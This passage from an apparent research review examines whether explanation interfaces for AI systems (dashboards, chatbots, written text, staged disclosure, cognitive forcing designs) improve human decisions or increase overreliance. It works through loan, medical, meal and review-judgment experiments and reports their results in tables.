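He and colleagues used two measures of appropriate reliance, both limited to cases where the participant's first decision differed from the AI's recommendation. There were two possible answers, so either that decision or the recommendation had to be right.

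*Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the participant switched to the AI's answer:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first decision and a correct recommendation

*Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the participant kept the original answer:

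relative self-reliance = correct first decisions kept ÷ all cases with a correct first decision and a wrong recommendation

Suppose a loan officer's first decision is wrong for ten applicants for whom the AI's advice is correct. If the officer switches to the AI's advice for six of them, the officer's relative AI reliance is 0.6. For five other applicants, the officer's first decision is correct and the AI's advice is wrong. If the officer keeps the first decision for one of them, relative self-reliance is 0.2. A perfect score is 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

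| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted conversation | Evaluative conversation | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

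The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant (p = 0.059). Self-reliance fell significantly (p < 0.001) and was lower in all four groups with explanations than in the group without. The evidence that AI reliance rose is weaker. Only the group with the scripted conversation differed from the group without explanations, and the overall test (p = 0.026) missed the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses.

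These averages also show how well people told correct recommendations from wrong ones. Seven of the ten recommendations were correct, so an agreement of 0.74 and an accuracy of 0.62 imply that people without explanations accepted about 76% of the correct recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives about 86% and 85% for people with the dashboard, and about 87% and 93% for people with the GPT-4 agent.

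Their accuracy did not fall because correct recommendations outnumbered incorrect ones. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had accepted its recommendations at the same rates, the dashboard would have lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points. With the actual AI, a person who accepted every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, more often than the average participant in any group.

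The measure of self-reliance is limited because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, so it depends on at most three decisions per person. The researchers also chose two of those three from cases where the model was confident, and explanations of confident mistakes may look especially convincing. Mistakes in borderline cases might have been easier to catch.

He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan, so its very low self-reliance needs confirmation. The dashboard result comes from the planned experiment.

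### Whether people understood the model better

He et al. say in their abstract that the conversational interface can improve understanding of the AI system and increase trust compared with the dashboard. Their tests give this little support. They had predicted that conversation would improve understanding, but participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted versions of the conversational interface.

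For a more objective measure, the researchers also asked participants after each decision to name the three features that had influenced them most, and compared these with the SHAP ranking for that applicant. The GPT-4 group's answers matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the dashboard group and both scripted groups.

In the trust ratings, people who had explanations rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who had none. These ratings did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the conversations, but they were marginally higher with scripted conversation, which the researchers counted as partial support for their prediction. They found no effect of the interface on the other two trust scales, which covered the AI's reliability and general trust in it.

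Participants who found the explanations useful agreed with the AI more often (r = 0.36) and were less self-reliant (r = −0.30). A bank that chose an interface because its officers rated the explanations highly might therefore lead them to accept more errors. Participants who matched the SHAP ranking of features more closely were more accurate (r = 0.33) but also less self-reliant (r = −0.30). People who knew which features the model used apparently tended to adopt its reasoning, including its mistakes. These correlations do not establish causes, and people who already agreed with the model would also be more likely to name the same features.

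He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. This is plausible, since Chromik and colleagues had found that people became less confident in their understanding of SHAP after being examined on it. But He and colleagues did not examine their participants in this way. People may also have accepted more recommendations simply because each one came with more material that seemed to support it.

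In the GPT-4 conversations, the 61 participants made 1,946 queries, about three per applicant, and around 40% of these were suggested by the interface. After one explanation, participants tended to ask for a different kind, but few looked at more than three per applicant. Some asked the agent directly whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. This invites a second recommendation from the same source, which a reviewer might mistake for independent confirmation.

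### Testing several methods against one

The loan experiment compared people who saw five explanation methods with people who saw none. No group saw only one method, such as SHAP, so the experiment cannot show whether several methods work better or worse than one. If a SHAP-only group had also scored 0.29 on self-reliance, the other four tabs would have made no difference. A score of 0.45 would have suggested that the extra tabs did harm, and a score of 0.15 would have suggested that they helped people resist a misleading chart.

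Cau and Spano's loan experiment, which tested single methods, cannot replace the missing group either. It used different loan requests and participants, so a difference between the two experiments could have many causes.

*Benefits of Using Multiple Post-Hoc Explanations for Machine Learning* (2023) describes an experiment in which people made predictions about e-sports with the help of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The researchers explained the model's output in three ways: rules that approximate the model, LIME and nearest neighbours. In the abstract, they conclude that working with several forms of explanation is feasible and report that they measured its usefulness and considered users' preferences. They do not claim there that people made better predictions with the combination than with one method.

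The researchers also point to the difficulty of the case and whether the user already agreed with the AI. Both could change the value of a second explanation. For example, timings recorded by Spillner and colleagues suggest that users may not read it when the AI agrees with them.

To test two methods directly, researchers need four groups: no explanation, SHAP alone, a counterfactual alone, and both. Comparing the last group with each of the single-method groups would show what the second explanation adds. The researchers would also have to record which explanations people opened, because a person who ignores the second tab has in effect received only one. Such an experiment need not be much bigger than the one on loans, for which He and colleagues calculated that they needed 244 participants to detect a medium-sized difference among four groups. Detecting a small benefit from the second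 explanation would take more people.

Extra time on the case is another possible cause. Two explanations usually take longer to read than one, and that time might improve a decision even if the second explanation were useless. In the loan experiment, the groups with conversation spent 45 to 62 minutes, compared with 34 for the dashboard and 22 for no explanation. Part of the extra time came from a rule requiring people to view at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation. A group with one explanation and a longer minimum reading time would help separate the effect of time from the effect of a second explanation.

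### Dashboard or conversation

Conversation might make a collection of methods easier to use because reviewers can ask a question without knowing which method answers it. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) compared a dashboard with a conversational assistant in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*. Both explained a decision tree that predicts heart disease, using the same methods: SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if analysis.

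The study is very small. Ten people took part, but the researchers excluded five because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation. The remaining five had backgrounds in healthcare, and most were students. Each used both interfaces, in varying order, to answer six questions about the model and its predictions for particular patients. One question asked for an opinion. The results for the other five were:

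| Task | Conversational assistant | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Find the prediction for a patient | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| Find the effect of changing one feature | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| Describe the model (assistant) or the dataset (dashboard) | 4 of 5 correct | 2 full answers, 1 fragment, 2 "can't find" |
| Name the feature that contributed most to a patient's prediction | 4 of 5 gave the patient's top feature | 5 of 5 gave the top feature for the model as a whole |
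| Explore changes that alter the prediction | 5 full answers | 4 full answers, 1 gave up |

The largest gap was on the feature that contributed most. The assistant returned the SHAP scores for the individual patient, whereas the dashboard placed local and global charts next to each other. Barbu and colleagues conclude that participants confused the two types of chart. If so, showing several explanations together can mislead reviewers. A loan officer, for example, could make the same mistake and tell an applicant that the refusal was mainly due to the feature that matters most across all applicants.

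The evidence for this confusion is not entirely clear. All five participants named a feature called "thal", but Barbu and colleagues do not say which feature had the highest score for that patient. One participant wrote "thal = 3.0" and mentioned an "average of population" entry, which sounds like the base value in a SHAP chart for one patient, so this person may have been reading the right chart. The two interfaces also had different questions about the model and the dataset, so that row of the table is not a direct comparison.

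Participants rated the assistant higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, with a median difference of two points on a five-point scale. Trust and willingness to use the interface again did not differ at the median. The participant with the most clinical experience gave both interfaces the same ratings. All three participants interviewed afterwards recommended combining the two interfaces, for instance by adding a chat panel to the dashboard.

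These tasks test whether people can find information. Nobody had to decide whether to accept a prediction, so the study does not show whether either interface would have helped a clinician notice a mistake. The loan experiment measured this, and its dashboard and scripted conversation had similar results.

Conversation also introduces new errors. In the heart-disease assistant, a language model only chooses which analysis to run, and the software displays the results in fixed templates. The language model never sees the scores, so it cannot misreport them, but it can run the wrong analysis or pick the wrong patient. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 turns of conversation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which they used with participants, made exactly the right calls to the software in 87% of the turns, but in only 2 of the 15 where a request conflicted with something earlier in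 the conversation. When the user had not named a patient, two of the other models sometimes used patient 0 or 1 without saying so. In lending, the same error could give a loan officer an accurate explanation of the wrong applicant's refusal.

People may also lose track of which system made the prediction. One participant, when asked to describe the predictive model, named Gemini instead of the decision tree. A reviewer who makes this mistake could judge the prediction by how well the assistant writes.

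### Conversation about a single explanation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, used conversation to help people understand one explanation. Their 60 participants, none of whom had done research on explainable AI, each saw an explanation from one of four attribution methods for images: LIME, GradCAM, Integrated Gradients or SHAP. A third of them discussed the explanation with EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had trained for this purpose. Another third discussed it with LLaVA-1.5, the general model EMCEE was based on, and the rest studied the explanation alone for 15 minutes, about as long as the average conversation.

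Before and after this session, participants did a test in which they compared three image classifiers. The classifiers gave the same answers for five images but had different explanations, and participants had to work out which one would be most accurate on new images. They also rated their understanding and trust on seven-point scales. Averaged over the four attribution methods, the results were:

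| | Studied alone | Talked to LLaVA-1.5 | Talked to EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice of classifier, before → after | 45% → 47% | 46% → 54% | 46% → 67% |
| Self-rated understanding, before → after | 4.15 → 4.10 | 3.90 → 4.70 | 3.90 → 5.20 |
| Trust in the explanations, before → after | 4.05 → 4.08 | 4.14 → 4.44 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

The improvement in choosing a classifier differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.007). The people who studied alone had a similar amount of time, so extra time is unlikely to explain EMCEE's benefit. This is stronger evidence for conversation than the loan experiment provides, but it concerns a different outcome. Participants had no recommendation to accept or reject, so they could not over-rely on one.

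The test also favoured people who judged explanations by how sensible they looked, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations. This let them check whether participants could read the charts, but a model auditor could not assume that a more accurate classifier would have more reasonable explanations.

The choice of attribution method made a bigger difference than the conversation did. Before any conversation, participants chose correctly about 79% of the time with GradCAM and 21% with Integrated Gradients, and EMCEE raised the Integrated Gradients figure only to 44%. Each combination of method and group had only five participants, so the exact figures could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Still, a designer may gain more by replacing a confusing chart than by adding a chatbot to explain it.

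Participants asked the two chatbots 358 questions. Of these, 87 were about basic concepts and 168 were about the explanation on the screen. The other 103 went beyond that explanation and included requests for explanations of other predictions or comparisons with other methods. Some people evidently want another explanation once they understand the first, which gives a little support to offering more on request.

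Three annotators rated a sample of 30 answers from each chatbot. Depending on the type of question, they judged an average of 80–87% of EMCEE's answers and 70–77% of LLaVA-1.5's to be factually correct. People who talked to LLaVA-1.5 also rated their understanding 0.8 points higher afterwards, although their choices of classifier improved by only eight percentage points. Both chatbots are far behind current language models, so newer ones may well make fewer mistakes, but they might still make people overconfident.

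### Written text beside a chart

A simpler option is to put a short written explanation next to the chart so that people do not have to ask questions. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people recruited online. Participants saw charts for seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. The charts covered SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots, variable importance and heat maps. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts appeared alone first in half of the design and with text first in the other half.

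The language model received an image of the chart and details of the predictive model and the task. Its text followed a fixed structure: the AI's purpose, the type of chart, how to read it, what it showed in this case, an example or analogy, and what it meant in practice.

After each chart, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction. With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01 (both p < 0.001). Understanding improved in all seven scenarios, by 0.19 to 0.53 points, and by about the same amount for local and global charts. Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their results were similar.

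The loan experiment lacked this kind of comparison between a chart alone and a chart with text. However, the text here described the result of the explanation method behind the chart and added background, so it did not test a second method. The outcomes were also ratings, which do not show whether participants could read the charts correctly or would have made better decisions.

The increase in trust may not have come entirely from understanding the charts. The language model had instructions to present explanations as support for human decisions and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. Its text for the circuit board therefore included an earlier study's finding that heat maps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and faultless boards) from 88.6% to 96.3%. People who saw only the chart did not get this encouraging information. Separating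 its effect would require another version of the text that described the chart without mentioning performance.

Truss and colleagues' statistical analysis suggests that increased understanding accounted for almost all of the increase in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points). But the study measured trust and understanding with one question each, and participants answered the two together. A text that made people feel more positive in general would raise both answers and could produce the same result. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not establish the cause.

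Participants spent about 5% longer on a page when it included the text, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.092). The text may have saved them time they would otherwise have spent working out the chart, or many may have only skimmed it, like the participants in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues.

People who said they used explanation tools less often gained more from the text. Some caution is needed here too, because 59% of participants said they used such tools at least weekly. That is surprisingly high for the general public, and some participants may have been thinking of ordinary AI tools such as chatbots.

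An earlier version of the study, with 63 different participants and texts by the older model GPT-4o, produced slightly larger increases of 0.43 points for understanding and 0.30 for trust. Using a more capable language model therefore did not clearly improve the ratings. Its texts might still have been more accurate, since these ratings would not necessarily reflect accuracy.

Clinicians may also prefer charts in a more readable form. Barbu and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 63 surgeons and physicians considered recommendations about blood products before operations. Formats designed for clinicians scored higher than plain SHAP charts on acceptance, trust and usability. Higher acceptance is an advantage only if the recommendations are right. This needs testing, because the GPT-4 agent in the loan experiment also turned charts into readable prose, and people who used it kept only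 11% of their correct decisions when the AI disagreed.

Written text could also prevent misreadings. The text for the circuit board included a warning that the heat map showed where the model had detected a problem, but not why. Xuan and colleagues worry that people will fill in this kind of missing information themselves. Truss and colleagues did not test whether the warning worked. They could test it by asking participants what the heat map leaves out, and then including some wrong predictions to see whether people who had read the text rejected more of them.

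## Experiments on showing explanations in stages

A system can present explanations in a fixed order or show more detail when the reviewer asks for it (progressive disclosure). Researchers have also tested having reviewers judge the case themselves before they see the AI's recommendation.

Most evidence about overreliance comes from experiments where people decide before seeing the AI's advice, and from similar designs. These experiments hold back the recommendation as well as the explanation. The evidence for showing detail on request comes mainly from interviews.

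### Detail on request

Progressive disclosure is an old idea in interface design. Early word processors hid their advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, applied the idea to AI explanations after two studies of the E-meter, a program that estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was.

Participants wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week, so they could compare the program's rating with how they had felt. The program gave a positive or negative weight to each of the 600 words that best predicted mood and combined the weights of those that appeared in the text. On a scale from 0 to 100, its ratings were off by about 16 points on average. Participants used one of two versions of the program, both with the same model. The document-level version showed only a gauge for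 the whole text, while the word-level version also coloured each word according to its weight.

Study 1 analysed data from 74 people. Before using the program, they watched animations of both versions with Latin filler text and expected the word-level version to be slightly more accurate (average rating 4.57, compared with 4.24). After writing with each version in turn, 37 people preferred the word-level version and 37 the document-level version, and they trusted the two about equally. Thirteen people gave the distracting colours as a reason for preferring the gauge alone, but scores on a workload questionnaire did not differ between the versions (p = 0.95).

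Some people preferred the simpler display because they misunderstood it. Of those who chose the gauge alone, 24% said it took the context of their writing into account, although the model used only individual words. The gauge also hid mistakes. One participant preferred it because the word-level version marked "isolated" as unimportant, when that word was central to their most negative thought. A loan officer in the same position would need to see the mistake.

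More detail could also make a correct result look wrong. Several people in Study 2 thought the model had made an error when it gave the word "I" a slightly negative weight, although research has linked frequent use of "I" to low mood. Four participants thought the coloured words contradicted the gauge. One counted more green words than red and did not realise that a single strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

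For Study 2, Springer and Whittaker interviewed twelve students while they used the program, and analysed ten of the interviews. Six of the twelve saw the coloured words as they typed. The other six saw them only after they finished writing and clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One participant tried to click the button again, hoping for a list of reasons.

This led Springer and Whittaker to propose a longer sequence. The first click would open a sentence about how the rating worked. The next would show the few most important words, and further clicks would add the remaining words and information about the data and the model. For a medical model, the layers would be a risk score with a short text, then the most important features, then similar patients, and finally a what-if tool.

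The researchers inferred this design from participants' comments and did not test it. Nobody used the full sequence, and the interviews did not measure whether the six people with the button understood the program better than the six without it. Study 1 compared two amounts of detail, both always visible. *Progressive Disclosure* therefore gives reasons to try the design but no estimate of its effect. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) plans a similar arrangement, with a plain-language summary, highlighted passages for those who expand it, and a ranking of features underneath. It leaves both building and testing this arrangement to future work.

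Detail on request can help only the people who open it. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people opened evidence on the same screen far more often than people in earlier studies clicked links to outside websites. Those studies concern evidence, not explanations, but a chart that takes three clicks to reach will probably also have few readers.

People may also open the detail in the wrong cases. Springer and Whittaker noticed that their participants looked closely at how the program worked mainly when a result surprised them. Suppose a lending model makes 20 wrong recommendations, of which 5 surprise the loan officer and 15 look plausible. If the officer opens the detail for 4 of the surprising ones and 3 of the plausible ones, the detail can reveal at most 7 errors, even if reading it every time would have revealed all 20.

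In a study of very small devices, *Less or More* (2025) found that people accepted more AI recommendations when a structured explanation was always visible than when it appeared adaptively. Keeping an explanation permanently in view could therefore increase overreliance if some of the recommendations are wrong.

### Methods in sequence or together

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) compared presenting explanations one after another with presenting them together. They added three methods to DashAI, an open-source program for training models without writing code: partial dependence plots, SHAP scores, and permutation feature importance, which measures how much a model's performance drops when the values of one feature are shuffled. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts took part. Half of each group generated and studied the explanations one at a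 time, and the other half generated and studied all three together.

Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the two arrangements (Mann–Whitney U = 38, p = 0.38). The test compares every person in one group with every person in the other and counts how often each group's member gave the higher rating. With ten people in each group there are 100 pairs, so a U of 38 means that one arrangement was rated higher in 38 pairs and the other in 62, with ties counted as half for each. If the arrangement made no difference, the expected split would be 50 to 50.

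A result like this doesn't show that the arrangements are equally good. With groups of ten, one arrangement would have to be rated higher in at least 77 of the 100 pairs for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range of about 37 to 87 pairs for the higher-rated arrangement, so it could be slightly worse than the other or far better. To establish equivalence, researchers must decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter and show that the whole plausible range lies within that limit. Even detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) with 80% probability takes about 64 people per group.

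The problem is worse for the question designers would most like to answer, whether novices do better with explanations shown in sequence and experts with all of them at once. Each of these comparisons has only five people per arrangement, which gives 25 pairs, and one arrangement would have to win at least 23 of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

The two groups' experiences probably also overlapped, because the task list ends with generating and comparing all three methods together. Abarca and colleagues also did not vary which method came first. Completion rates for the explanation tasks ranged from 80% to 100%, so both arrangements seem usable, but participants did not have to accept or reject a prediction.

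Showing a second explanation later may not correct a misreading of the first. In interviews in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants drew conclusions that an explanation did not support, and seeing the appropriate explanation afterwards did not reliably change how they interpreted the original. In lending, an officer who sees an attribution score of 8 points for credit enquiries might think that removing the enquiries would change the score by 8 points, and might still believe this after seeing the true what-if result. The tool in *Explanation Navigator* therefore first states what the explanation covers, then directs people to a complementary one. Its online experiment is designed to test whether the statement is enough by itself and whether the complementary explanation adds anything.

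### The order of correct and wrong outputs

First impressions depend on the cases a reviewer sees as well as on the explanations. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 116 people the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. The participants were either novices or people with at least a year of university courses in entomology. A simulated AI system labeled each photograph and highlighted the parts that supposedly supported the label. It labeled 19 of the photographs correctly (47.5%). Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

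Experienced participants who began with the errors reported less trust, on average, than any other group. Those who began with correct labels changed their trust the most as the errors appeared. Novices tended to over-rely on the system in either order because they could not recognise its mistakes.

According to Ma's survey, a later study by Nourani and others found an effect on decisions too, with people making more errors when they saw the system's strengths early and fewer when they saw its weaknesses early. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) cites a study in which the order of correct and wrong outputs affected people's performance and their understanding of the system more than explanations did.

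These results mean that a bank should not train officers only on cases the model gets right. Anyone testing the order of explanations also has to randomise the order of the cases, because a run of early model errors in one group could look like an effect of the explanations. The results don't show whether a counterfactual should come before an attribution chart.

### Building up one explanation

A sequence can also add detail to one explanation instead of moving between methods. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, took the idea from teaching, where students learn a simple theory first and its exceptions later. They explained a model of house prices by giving each feature a factor, a price per unit. The same factors apply to all typical houses, and larger houses get an additional increment:

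estimated price = constant + sum of (base factor + increment) × feature value

For houses under 2,500 square feet, the increments are zero, and each thousand square feet adds $95,000. For larger houses, the increment for living area is $120,000, so each thousand square feet adds $215,000. The training procedure penalises large increments to keep as many as possible at zero, so users have fewer numbers to remember.

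Bo and colleagues compared this explanation with three others. All four approximate a more complicated model, so the table includes how far each one's estimate was from that model's prediction, on average:

| Explanation | What users see | Average gap from the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Global | One set of factors for all houses | $68,400 |
| Subglobal | Two separate sets, for typical and larger houses | $48,500 |
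| Incremental | One set, plus increments for larger houses | $53,800 |
| Local | A new set for each house, from LIME | $32,400 |

The researchers interviewed 14 students, then ran an experiment with 160 people recruited online, each of whom saw one type of explanation. Participants predicted the AI's price for each of 30 houses, first without the explanation and then with it. At the end, they tried to recall the factors.

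When no explanation was visible, people who had learned from global explanations mispredicted the AI's price by $270,100 on average, compared with $172,600 for the other three groups combined. When the explanation was visible, their average error was $145,100 and the other groups' was $66,000. People with incremental or global explanations took about 47 seconds per prediction, compared with 56 for the other two groups.

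Subglobal explanations are the most informative comparison, because they divide the houses in the same way as incremental explanations but do not build one set of factors on the other. The two groups understood the AI about equally well, and recall was not significantly better with incremental explanations. The gain in understanding therefore probably came from treating larger houses separately, and the layered format mainly saved time.

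The experiment didn't test a teaching sequence either. Participants saw a random selection of typical and larger houses, so they did not necessarily learn the simple rule before its exceptions. They were also asked only to predict the AI's output. Bo and colleagues left decision-making for later work, partly because people's existing knowledge and goals would complicate the results. Another 336 people failed the screening, which included questions on reading the factors, so the format may be harder for ordinary users than these results suggest.

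### Deciding before advice

Even well-arranged explanations could fail because people do not think about them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general rule about whether to follow an AI system and seldom evaluate its individual explanations. They tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt a quick decision to make people think. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

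The analysis included 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI system recommended replacements and showed how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was. For a quarter of the meals, the system recommended replacing the wrong ingredient.

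Two ordinary designs showed the recommendation and explanation immediately, one of them with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Three forcing designs held them back:

- *Update*: participants decided alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.
- *On demand*: participants had to click a button to see the recommendation and its explanation.
- *Wait*: both appeared after 30 seconds.

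A further condition had no AI. Each participant used two of the designs.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
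| Trusted the AI's suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003), but participants still found the right ingredient much less often than people working alone on the same meals. Overall accuracy did not improve. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient in roughly 72% of meals with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs, so the extra caution also led them to miss some good advice.

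The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in their results. The experiment therefore supports interrupting people, but it does not show that deciding first is better than a 30-second wait. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people predicting outcomes such as loan defaults did better if they made an unassisted decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

The forcing designs helped but took more effort, and people found them significantly more complex than the ordinary ones. Trust and willingness to use the system fell slightly on average, but these drops could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI, however, people caught fewer of the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system more.

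### Who benefits from forcing designs

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking). The figures below run from the ordinary designs to the forcing designs:

| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
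| Also chose the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |

They conclude that forcing designs help people with a high need for cognition more and could therefore widen the gap between them and people with a low need for cognition. The evidence is mixed. Both groups became significantly better at finding the ingredient, by similar amounts. The other two improvements were significant only in the high-scoring group, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the groups' gains differ. The low-scoring group also showed no loss of trust, so they might accept a stricter design more readily.

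A later result fits the worry about unequal benefits better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Results about meals may therefore not carry over to professional judgements with serious consequences.

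The diabetes study by Chen and colleagues and the loan experiment by He and colleagues also asked every participant to decide before seeing the AI's advice, and overreliance remained high in both. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may still have reduced overreliance somewhat.

A forcing design can require reviewers to do more than give an early answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 participants writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. An AI system produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer questions about the plan before reviewing the draft. One group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third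 answered both sets. A control group answered no questions.

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the two sets of questions may have been ineffective or even harmful. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, so their opinions again did not match what worked. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier research on overreliance had mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers, so the study extends forcing designs to a new kind of task.

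Interrupting people is only useful if they can then check the AI's output. *AI Watchdog* cites a series of five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. A loan officer can quickly rerun the model with a different number of enquiries, but working out from a SHAP chart whether the model has handled the enquiries wrongly may take longer than assessing the applicant from scratch.

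### A staged screen for the loan officer

In the first loan example, the model recommends refusing an applicant whose four credit enquiries, as the officer knows, all came from one search for a loan. A staged screen for this case could look like this:

| Step | What happens | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide alone | The officer reads the file and records "approve", with the single loan search as the reason | Forcing designs reduced overreliance on meals (Buçinca and colleagues), but three interventions failed in psychiatric decisions (*AI Watchdog*) |
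| 2. See the recommendation | The screen shows "refuse", the 40% estimate and the 30% cut-off, without an explanation | None for holding the explanation back at this point |
| 3. Question an assumption | The officer answers one question: what does the recommendation take for granted about this applicant? | Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance in writing tasks (Ghosh and colleagues); none in lending |
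| 4. Check it | The officer changes four enquiries to one, and the model switches to approval | Explanations helped when checking was easy (five studies cited in *AI Watchdog*); none for putting this check before a chart |
| 5. Open more if needed | A button opens the SHAP chart, with a sentence on what its scores do not show, and then similar customers | Interviews only (Springer and Whittaker; *Explanation Navigator*); no measured benefit for decisions |
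| 6. Decide again | The officer confirms or changes the first decision and gives a reason | None for asking for a second reason |

In step 3, the officer should notice that the model counts the enquiries as four separate attempts to borrow. Step 4 shows that the refusal depends on this. The officer answers only one question on the screen because Ghosh and colleagues found no benefit from combining two sets. The check also stays outside the button in step 5, since an officer who already meant to refuse would have little reason to click it.

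The evidence for individual steps doesn't show that the whole sequence works, and six steps might be too slow for small loans. A bank could test the sequence by having officers decide alone and then randomly assigning them either steps 2 to 6 or a single page with the same content. Since both groups would decide first, any difference between them would come from the later stages. Adding a third group that saw the recommendation immediately would show the effect of deciding alone first. The bank would also need to record when officers press the button in step 5, to find out whether they open the detail in cases where the model is wrong.

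## Interfaces that choose the explanation for the user

The staged screen would show every loan officer the same steps for every applicant. An adaptive interface might instead give a new officer a written reason and an experienced officer a SHAP chart.

An interface that chooses the explanation for the user needs signals, a rule for turning them into a choice, and a measure of whether the choice was good. The signals can describe the person (expertise, past decisions), the question the person asked, or the model's confidence in the case. The measure matters as much as the rule, because an interface that learns from satisfaction ratings will select explanations that people like, and in several of the experiments on single explanations, the explanations people liked did not improve their decisions.

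Researchers have tried four kinds of selection rule:

| Selection rule | Signals | What it chooses | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The model's confidence | Reasons for one answer or for two | Accuracy of people's decisions |
| Case-based recommendation | The type of AI system and the questions its users ask | A combination of explanation methods | Users' ratings |
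| Reinforcement learning | The topic, the person's traits and past answers, and whether the AI is right | How much help to show | Accuracy, or what people learn |
| Rewriting by a language model | The user's profile, with estimates of attention and understanding | Tone, detail and format | Whether the user accepts the explanation |

### A confidence threshold

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested a rule that uses only the model's confidence. In most earlier studies, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, who would have done best by always following it. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

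Participants recruited online judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI's accuracy was 84% on the reviews and 65% on the test questions. In pilots, people working alone had scored 85–87% on the reviews and 67% on the test questions. Each condition had about 100 participants.

The idea for the rule came from a pilot on the beer reviews. Highlighting the words that supported the AI's answer made people slightly more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlighting words for both answers weakened this effect. The adaptive version highlighted words for the AI's answer alone when the AI's confidence was high, and for both answers when it was low. In lending, the officer would see only reasons for refusal when the model was confident in that answer, and reasons for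 and against when it was not.

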